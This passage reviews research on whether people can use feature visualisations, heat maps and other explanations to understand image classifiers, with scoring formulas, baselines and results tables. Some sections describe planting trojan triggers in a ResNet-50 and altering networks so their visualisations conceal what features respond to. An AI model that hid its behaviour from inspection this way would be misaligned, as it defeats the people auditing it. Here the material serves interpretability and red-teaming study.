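The neighbours also made people worse at the easy part of the task. The control group sorted 98.1% of the images correctly, and the group shown neighbours sorted 94.9% correctly. The second figure understates the effect because it includes the first block, before that group had seen any neighbours. Its accuracy was 98.9% in that block, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, when the neighbours were on the screen. On two images it fell to 73% and 56%, while the control group scored 99%. Those two images account for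 roughly a third of the overall drop, so the effect was strong on a few images and weak on most.

Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, adopting the machine's view of an image rather than attributing a human view to the machine. The data would also fit if participants saw the image correctly but doubted themselves when four pictures of another sport appeared below it, or if they answered for the whole display rather than the image alone. In each case, an explanation changed what people reported about an image they could otherwise sort almost perfectly.

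A feature visualisation could have a similar effect. Someone who has just looked at a picture full of squares may notice faint squares in a photograph that they would otherwise have described as a teapot on a cloth. In the label-blind comparison, the random control feature's picture could prompt people in the same way, but they selected that feature for only 16.63% of photographs. This limits how large the effect could be for patterns unrelated to the photograph. Suggestion is probably strongest when the pattern is partly present, as it often will be for a feature that is active on the image. An experimenter could measure the effect by having people describe or mark the patterns in a photograph before they see any visualisation.

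## Experiments on predicting when a feature responds

Annotators in the label-blind comparison could match a feature's picture to a photograph only if the picture made clear what activates the feature, which Wong and colleagues assumed it did. Other researchers have tested this assumption by showing people pictures of a feature and asking them to predict how it responds to a new image. The experimenter can check each prediction by running the new image through the network and reading off the activation.

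### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran their two-photograph task on GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate a feature very strongly, and the other showed nine that activate it very weakly. The middle showed two new photographs from opposite ends of a ranking of 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activate the feature. Participants picked the one they expected to activate the feature strongly. The features came from layers throughout the network, not just the last hidden layer.

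In a second experiment, the researchers also varied how many references people saw. The margins are two standard errors.

| References | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

Without references, participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%. Synthetic images therefore help people predict a feature's response, though ordinary photographs help more. Experts did no better than lay people, and features that look easy to interpret were only slightly easier to predict than random ones.

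The last row is closest to the label-blind comparison, where annotators saw one synthetic picture per feature. Someone who knew the answer in 28% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 64%, so a single synthetic picture is only modestly informative on this network. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network produces clearer pictures, so their annotators probably found the task easier.

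Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph. Three participants said the weakly activating references were important to their decisions, and this later turned out to matter a great deal.

### Choosing between two parts of one photograph

People can tell which of two photographs activates a feature more without knowing which part of the photograph the feature responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the same group tested whether people can also identify that part. They took a photograph that strongly activates a feature and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the feature more.

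The experiment had more than 12,000 trials. Crowd workers scored 67% with synthetic reference images and 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds. Those who saw no reference images scored 60%.

People could score 60% without the references because a patch over a dog's head usually lowers an activation more than a patch over the sky, whatever the feature is. The researchers tested two simple rules that ignore the feature: choosing the copy whose main object is less covered, and choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied area. Each rule scored 63%. With the references, people scored about seven points higher than without them and about four points higher than either rule. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the small gain, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

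This result is relevant to the claim of presence. If synthetic pictures help people so little in finding the responsible part of a photograph, an annotator who correctly matches a picture to a photograph may still be looking at the wrong part. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape, so they may have covered some patterns badly, and the network was again an ordinary GoogLeNet.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

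Zimmermann and colleagues later ran the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet to much larger and more accurate models. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all of them. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made features easier to understand, and features in the newest designs were slightly harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions, by taking the test photographs from less extreme points in the ranking. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the feature more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic.

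A misclassified photograph is rarely among the few images that activate a feature most, so the good results on extreme images don't necessarily carry over to the label-blind comparison. Annotators in that comparison still distinguished the predicted-class feature from a random one very well. The network's adversarial training may explain part of this, and Zimmermann and colleagues' results can't settle the question because they didn't run the harder version of their task on their own adversarially trained network. The random feature was also easy to rule out.

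Their data also suggest that Wong and colleagues may not have made the majority votes any more accurate by giving confident annotators more weight. Confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when the references were photographs, but for two networks at most when the references were synthetic.

### Scoring 60% with useless references

Zimmermann and colleagues compared their scores with a chance level of 50%, because each trial has two options. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether that is the right comparison. (Colin also led the 2021 study in which people learned to predict a classifier of huskies and wolves.)

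They noticed that people can find the answer by elimination. In their example, the weakly activating references make it obvious that the feature is not a corn detector. A participant who sees corn in one of the two test photographs can therefore choose the other without knowing what the feature does respond to. This works because the wrong test photograph comes from the same end of the ranking as the weakly activating references, so it tends to resemble them.

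To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating references and the two test photographs but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 for the feature. Photographs from the middle of the ranking give almost no information about what activates the feature, so people who relied only on understanding what activates it should have scored 50%.

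| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Both scores are clearly above 50%. Someone who could eliminate the wrong photograph in 20% of trials, and guessed in the others, would score 60%. Eliminating it in 7% of trials would be enough to match the score for the transformer. The test photographs alone probably don't reveal the answer, because Borowski and colleagues' participants scored close to 50% when they saw nothing else. If so, the extra points must come mainly from the weakly activating references. It is less clear why these references help more with ResNet-50. Its weakly activating photographs may be more alike, which would make the odd one out easier to spot.

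### What a measured baseline does to a ranking

Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. ResNet-50's features seem easier to understand if we compare these raw scores, but the transformer's do if we subtract each network's own baseline. The transformer is 26.4 points above its baseline (Colin and colleagues give 27, presumably from unrounded scores), and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own.

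Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, however. A network with a high baseline has less room above it: ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points, and the transformer 46.4. Suppose that people understand the feature in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)\,b$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
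|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy, $a$ | 83% | 80% |
| Measured baseline, $b$ | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share understood, $k$ | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this measure the two networks are nearly tied. Even with plain subtraction, the transformer leads by only three or four points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points from sampling error in the four percentages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the published order was unreliable, but only weak evidence that the reverse order is correct.

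Both corrections are approximate because they assume that people use elimination just as often when the strongly activating references are informative. Someone who can see what the feature responds to may not use elimination.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-photograph task with two tasks that offer no wrong option to eliminate. In one, people click where they think the feature responds in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

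The features came from six vision transformers. A single neuron in these models often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then selected features that mattered to the model's predictions on a fixed set of 559 images.

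Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, heat maps showing where the feature responds in each, and a synthetic image. On networks like these, older methods tend to produce synthetic images full of fine-grained static. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method used here, which is designed to prevent the static by keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail the same as in ordinary photographs.

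A click's score depends on a heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heat-map value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below average and someone clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 94% of the others, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.9. A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

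That chance level is calculated, and it differs slightly from the average score for clicking on random pixels, which is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example. People also tend to click on objects rather than at random, and features often respond to objects. In the occlusion task, this sort of knowledge added ten points. A better baseline would be the score of people who click on the same photographs without having seen anything about the feature.

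The researchers used CLIP to score how well each description matched the image regions that activate the feature most. They did measure a baseline for this score, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people, and the table gives the medians for the first three measures.

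| Model | Clicks (0–100) | Description fits feature | Descriptions agree | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
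| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than the four general-purpose models of about the same size on all three measures of understanding. A model's classification accuracy was not significantly correlated with any of these measures. Features that respond to a small, well-defined region were easier to locate and describe, plausibly because a diffuse response leaves people to guess what the highlighted areas have in common. These correlations are tentative because they are based on only six models.

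The scores also depend on the heat-map method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different one, every model's score dropped by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still ranked first, but ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. People can evidently think a feature is clear when they have misunderstood it.

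### The chance level in the two-feature comparison

Annotators could also answer by elimination in the label-blind comparison, because they had to select at least one picture. If the teapot's spout points away from the camera, an annotator may rule out the picture of a spout and select the squares without having found any in the photograph.

Wong and colleagues measured a baseline with a random control feature, which serves much the same purpose as the photographs from the middle of the ranking. In both experiments, the researchers replaced the informative picture with one that had little connection to the answer and kept the rest of the trial the same. Photographs that don't fit the true-class picture should be just as common in trials with the control, where annotators choosing by elimination would pick the control. Annotators preferred the control for only about a tenth of the photographs,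 so elimination can explain only a small part of their preference for the predicted-class feature.

The measured rate was also far from the 50% that two options might suggest. Nobody could have calculated the measured rate in advance, because it depends on how well the true-class picture fits and how odd a random feature looks beside it. The same is true of the rate for a control matched on activation.

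Several of these studies report a figure of about 60%, but the figures measure different things, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. For ResNet-50, 60.0% of individual answers were correct when the strongly activating references were useless. In the label-blind comparison, the annotators' combined vote favoured the predicted-class feature over the true-class feature for 60% of photographs, and neither choice was wrong. These annotators never saw any weakly activating references, so they couldn't have used the strategy behind the ResNet-50 figure, and the similarity between the two figures doesn't show that they recognised nothing. The 60% in the occlusion task reflects people's knowledge of which parts of a photograph usually matter.

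### Visualisations that mislead

People who read a visualisation correctly will still be misled if it doesn't reflect how the feature responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that this mismatch is possible. They built networks in which a feature's visualisation is unrelated to its response to photographs.

To make one of these networks, they added a small detector to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The altered feature still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to doughnuts in synthetic images. Feature visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, so it produces a doughnut. The researchers could make the visualisation of every feature in the last layer show an arbitrary picture in this way, and the network's accuracy only dropped from 69.1% to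 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualisations of all 512 features in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Nobody tampered with the network in the label-blind comparison, so it matters more whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the classes of an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared the activations they cause in each layer with those caused by photographs. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same features as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The deep features in the label-blind comparison are at that end of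 the network, which is somewhat reassuring, though a visualisation and a photograph can still produce similar activations there in different ways.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what extreme images can reveal. Suppose that a feature's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and that we know exactly which images produce the 0 and the 10. If we predict 5 for every other image, we can never be wrong by more than 5. Unless we know a lot more about the network, no method that uses the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee that we can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to 0 or 10. This is because many functions share the same highest and lowest points but behave differently everywhere else.

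This describes the worst case, and real features are evidently easier to predict, since people scored 82% with synthetic references. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a network, not to confirm them, and always showing photographs that activate the feature as well. The second recommendation is hard to follow while hiding the class.

People may well follow an explanation even when it is wrong about the model. In *AtomEx* (2026), participants used a scorecard of visual evidence to predict whether a model would classify a photograph as, for example, a beagle. Their predictions matched the model's output on 57% to 65% of the photographs, depending on the category. On three photographs, the scorecard pointed to "yes" but the model's output was "no", and only 30% of predictions were correct. This is partly because participants tended to answer "yes", which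 they did for 64.9% of all photographs, although the model's output was "yes" for only half. But the reported figures imply that participants answered "yes" for only about half of the other photographs where the model's output was "no", compared with 70% for these three, so the scorecard probably influenced them too.

### Whether automatic scores agree with people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 features of GoogLeNet with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. With a reliable automatic score, researchers could check every feature before a study like the label-blind comparison, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that such scores are not yet good enough.

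In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had software describe each part of an image in words. A language model read the descriptions and a feature's activations, then inferred what the feature responds to. It used this explanation to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the score on one test from 0.35 to about zero, so the model's success depended on the images' content.

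Sixteen people also did the task. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, but this comes from 14 images and only two features, one for branches and one for water. The 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to very close. The model also predicted both features better than people did on average, so a feature with a high automatic score might still be hard for people to predict. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

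Automatic tests can have shortcuts similar to elimination. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes patterns in public evaluation data for language models. These patterns can inflate an explanation's score regardless of its content.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for features that match attributes people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. Some of the thousands of features will match by luck, so the team measured this baseline using an untrained autoencoder with random weights and subtracted its score. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, for example by turning a plain belly striped, and checked whether the matching features responded. Their own measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but the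 existing measures they tested did not. The annotations only record what is in a photograph, so finding out whether anyone can recognise a feature from its picture still requires a test with people.

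## Experiments in which the cause of the model's behaviour is known

People can match a picture to a photograph, or predict an activation, without knowing why the model gave its answer. To check people's answers about which cue a model uses, researchers train the model on images in which a chosen cue is correlated with a class, so that the model learns to rely on it. They then test whether people can identify that reliance.

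A network may not rely on a cue that researchers planted. The more careful studies therefore test this by adding or altering the cue after training and counting how often the prediction changes. Setting a deep feature to zero tests the network's reliance on that feature in a similar way.

### Invented animals

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used two computer-drawn animals, Peeky and Stretchy, that no participant could already know about. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits further in on Peeky than on Stretchy. Colour, posture, block shape (from cubes to spheres) and background colour also vary. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) had introduced the animals in *Two4Two* because people bring unequal prior knowledge to everyday photographs. In an earlier study with such photographs,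 some participants had started to reason about horse-riding equipment.

In some images the legs are so close to the boundary that their position doesn't reveal the animal. Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer in these images, so a network gains from using colour. Block shape doesn't help in these images. When the legs clearly show the animal, Peekies mostly have cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly have round ones, but when the legs are ambiguous, the block shape is too. Background and posture are unrelated to the animal.

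After training a network, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the network's score changed. The last column shows the fraction of that change explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Share of score change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
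| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing shape and changing bending flip almost the same share of predictions. Shape counts as relevant because changing it moves the score in a consistent direction, whereas changing bending can move it either way. The study's correct answers therefore describe the model's general tendencies, and an individual error can still depend on an attribute counted as irrelevant, such as the background.

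The main experiment had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable responses. One group saw a simple baseline of 50 images sorted into five columns by the model's score. The second saw counterfactuals, which were rows in which an image gradually changed so that the score moved from one animal towards the other. The third saw concepts, which were sets of images with highlighted regions that software had derived from the network's activations. Everyone then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model.

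| Attribute | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All answers | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Random answers would score 50%, and always answering "relevant" would score 60%. The difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant overall, so counterfactuals, the more elaborate method, helped little more than looking at the model's outputs. Concepts misled people, and that group called the background relevant 81% of the time and the legs only 46%. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so, like the heat maps of foxes, they couldn't show which property mattered.

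The strong results for sorted images don't clearly show that people can tell which features the network uses. Shape is correlated with leg position, which largely determines the score, so cubic blocks collect at one end of the grid and round blocks at the other. The grid would look much the same if the network ignored shape, and most people would presumably still call shape relevant. Colour is the harder test, because the network relies on it more than on shape but it differs less visibly between the columns. Only 59% of people answered correctly about colour, and 49% did in a preliminary study with the same baseline. The combined result is 63 of 114 people, which is not clearly better than guessing.

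Schuessler and colleagues had found something similar with 30 participants, who rated their agreement with hypotheses about another model on a seven-point scale, which has no fixed chance level. Most (83%) recognised that the leg position mattered, but only 43% found a planted colour cue and 47% a planted rotation cue.

Counterfactuals made colour easier to find because they show what changes as the model's score changes. They also slightly altered the background, although the model barely used it. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing the altered background, 12 concluded that it was relevant.

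### A photograph or its caption

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017; not the Kim of *HIVE*) wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on photographs with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify a cab by its appearance, by the word "cab" or by both. To find out which, they tested the networks on photographs without captions and concluded that a network relied on the image if its accuracy stayed high.

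They then showed heat maps to 50 Mechanical Turk workers, using two of the networks and two heat-map methods. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the image and of the caption on separate ten-point scales. Workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

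Fifty people did six tasks each, giving about 300 answers, so the margin of error is at least six points. Whenever one heat-map method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so the average may also combine results from maps that helped people and maps that misled them.

The researchers acknowledge that the known answer is only approximate here. A network that has learned both cues could classify captionless photographs well and still rely on the caption when there is one, so the test shows that the image is enough but not that it matters more than the caption. This objection is weaker for the network trained entirely on wrong captions, which had no reason to rely on them. Yet workers who saw that network's maps for cabs rated the image and the caption as about equally important.

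The paper's own method, TCAV, produces a score instead of a heat map. A user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures whether moving the network's activations toward that concept raises a class score. TCAV's scores agreed closely with the approximate answer, but the experiment didn't test whether people could use them.

### Rating defective models

Two studies led by Adebayo tested whether people would recommend a defective model. In the earlier one, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

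The defects included training on random labels, resetting the final layer and testing on unfamiliar breeds. All of these produce visibly wrong breed names, which were the main reason participants rejected the models. Another model was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas. On photographs with those backgrounds, a model like this can name breeds correctly by relying on the background, so its labels do little to help people notice the defect.

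| Heat-map method | Normal model, mean rating | Background model, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heat maps and rely on predictions instead. This seems too harsh for the background model. Ratings fell by more than a point and a half with two of the three methods, and most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they expected. But nobody rated the models without maps, so the odd backgrounds in the photographs may have been enough to make participants suspicious. The researchers also caution that people might rely less on labels in a field they know nothing about, and hiding class names creates that situation.

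In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the comparison missing from the earlier study. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They called a model defective only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class. The 200 participants rated dog-breed models on the same kind of scale as in the earlier study. Only one of the two groups knew that there might be such cues. The table gives median ratings.

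| Shown with the predictions | Unwarned, normal model | Unwarned, defective model | Warned, normal model | Warned, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and were given TCAV scores rejected the defective model. Unwarned participants lowered their rating from 4 to 3 when given heat maps or TCAV scores, which suggests that they had some doubt about the model but had not identified the defect. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone chooses, so it is most useful to people who already suspect the right concept.

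The heat maps are part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that marks only the planted cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with the text tag, maps from the defective model scored 0.71 to 0.88, and maps from a normal model, which does not depend on the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore cannot tell whether the model uses it.

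*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about unknown cues and proposes a standard way to score explanation methods. However, a good score would not show that people can find the cue.

Neither of the Adebayo studies has a chance level, because participants rated models and did not have to name the defect. A high rating also doesn't show that a participant missed the defect. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use although they knew it was biased. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a design that would partly solve these problems. People see explanations for two similarly accurate models, only one of which has a bug, and choose the model they prefer, so guessing would be right half the time.

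### Choosing a planted trigger from eight options

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberately trained link between a trigger and a wrong answer. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the model label any photograph "bullfrog". Others were styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the model answer "cicada".

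The researchers used nine methods to synthesise or assemble pictures of whatever drives the model towards the wrong class. For each trojan, participants saw up to ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 participants saw the pictures from each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine, for a total of 1,000 people.

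No single method helped people find the trigger more than 50% of the time on average. Showing all the pictures together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin, and no method worked for the style triggers.

Casper and colleagues visualised the ten features in the last hidden layer that most raised the score of the wrong class, but doing so helped less than visualising the class score itself. They suggest that a trigger acts through several features at once, and that many of the chosen features have little to do with it. But they chose the features by their effect on ordinary validation photographs, which mostly lack the trigger. Wong and colleagues used the misclassified photograph itself to choose features, which should identify the responsible feature more reliably. Their network was also adversarially trained, so the pictures of its features were clearer.

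### Removing concepts and exploring errors

Some newer user studies come closer to everyday debugging but don't score people against a known cause. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses classifiers that first score a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Six users marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, and the researchers removed those concepts and retrained the model. One dataset was Waterbirds, where water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land.

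The study measured success by accuracy on the group of photographs where the model does worst. For one classifier on Waterbirds, this accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% after removal of the concepts users had marked, and to 79.4% after retraining with the researchers' method. For another, removal lowered it from 25.8% to 13.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.9%. Accuracy can fall even when users mark the right concepts, because a model can rely so heavily on a background that it performs badly without it. These figures measure the whole repair process, not how many planted cues people found.

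Users could also mark "beach" or "forest" without knowing what the model uses, just by recognising that a background doesn't define a bird species and so shouldn't matter. When a language model did the marking for the second classifier, accuracy on the worst group after retraining was 58.3%, slightly higher than with the human users, though the results varied a lot between runs.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students a tool that ranks a news classifier's features by how often the model is wrong when they are active. The students explored it freely for 30 minutes, and nobody scored their conclusions. Some found features with high error rates where the model's mistakes seemed reasonable, but they couldn't tell from the short excerpts on screen whether the model or the label was wrong. A high error rate also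 doesn't show that a feature causes the errors, since it can be active on difficult articles without causing the model to misclassify them.

### Why finding a cause is harder than matching a pattern

To compare tasks with different numbers of options, we can again estimate the share of answers people knew, assuming that they guessed the rest.

| Task | Chance | Score | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
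| Which photograph activates a feature (nine strong and nine weak synthetic references) | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Which attributes matter, sorted images | 50% | 80.8% | 62% |
| Whether colour matters, sorted images | 50% | 59.2% | 18% |
| Whether image or caption matters more, heat maps | 50% | 52% | 4% |
| Which trigger, best single method | 12.5% | under 50% | under 43% |

The comparison is rough because the images, models and participants all differ, and it doesn't show that people always do worse when asked about a cause. They did about as well with the invented animals as in the matching task, but mostly on attributes whose role was visible in the images. They did much worse on colour, where the appearance of the images was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

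People need only one photograph and one picture to do the matching, but a single photograph can't show how the model would answer if the pattern were absent, as the teapot on wood and on plastic illustrated. To find the cause, they would need to see the model's answers for many scenes, with and without the chequered cloth.

A feature that causes a model's behaviour also often makes a classification more likely without determining it. Some of Sixt and colleagues' participants reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most of them missed the colour cue.

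A matching task also gives participants the candidate answers. Annotators in the label-blind comparison chose between two pictures, and Casper and colleagues' participants chose from eight options that included the trigger. An engineer with a faulty model has no such list. Knowing what sort of thing to look for can help a lot, as it did for the warned participants who rejected a defective model with TCAV.

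### Whether planted causes resemble natural ones

Casper and colleagues caution that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real bugs may be much harder to find. Their patches changed the model's answer on 92% to 98% of photographs, though the ordinary objects changed it on only 31% to 43%. They also chose triggers that the public would easily recognise. The causes of natural errors may have no name, and several may act together. In Wong and colleagues' model, for example, setting the top feature to zero corrected only about a quarter of the errors.

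In other ways planted causes are harder to identify. Everyday knowledge can suggest why a model might confuse a pier with a suspension bridge, but not that a fork makes a model answer "cicada". Low scores on planted triggers may therefore underestimate how often people can explain natural errors, though some of those explanations would come from prior knowledge.

Sixt and colleagues argue that if a method fails on their simple animals, it would probably also fail on natural images where several attributes occupy the same place. This seems reasonable, but success on the animals is weaker evidence of success on natural images, because natural cues can be much less visible than a red or blue body. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a person comparing pictures of patterns might never think to look for.

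## Interventions on the model and the image

Sixt and colleagues knew which attributes their network relied on because they had changed each one and recomputed the score. Researchers can investigate a natural error the same way, by changing either a feature's activation inside the network or the photograph itself. Neither test depends on what an annotator sees.

### What zeroing establishes

If zeroing a feature corrects the answer, the error depended on that feature, given the other activations. But if the answer stays the same, the feature may still have contributed a lot to the error.

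Take a simpler teapot scene, in which two features each add 4 to the score for "chessboard" and "teapot" scores 3.

| Feature set to zero | "Chessboard" | "Teapot" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 | Chessboard |
| Squares | 4 | 3 | Chessboard |
| Upright objects | 4 | 3 | Chessboard |
| Both | 0 | 3 | Teapot |

Zeroing either feature alone leaves the error in place, although each supplied half of the winning score. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares such cases to a philosophers' example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so taking one away changes nothing, which seems to imply that neither rock broke it. Mueller argues that neural networks are full of redundancy, so tests that remove one component at a time will systematically miss causes.

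One remedy is to record the predicted class's lead as well as the answer. Zeroing the squares cuts the lead from 5 to 1, so they mattered. Mueller notes that causes remain measurable when their effects add up, and in a decision layer they always do. Measuring causes is harder in earlier layers, where a unit's output can level off. If either of two active detectors is enough to push the unit close to its maximum, silencing one changes almost nothing.

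Mueller also recommends raising an activation where it is low. If the same teapot is on a plain cloth with nothing upright nearby, "chessboard" scores 0. Setting the squares feature to its value from the earlier image raises that score to 4, above the 3 for "teapot", so the model misclassifies the teapot as a chessboard.

A successful repair can also mislead. If "teapot" scored 6 in the original scene, zeroing either feature would correct the answer. Wong and colleagues attribute each error they could repair to a single feature, which is a little too strong. The test shows that the error would not have happened without that feature, but when the scores are close, the same may be true of several others.

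### Whether zero is a state the network reaches

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value because it may not be a component's neutral state. Researchers can instead substitute the component's average activation or its activation on some other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

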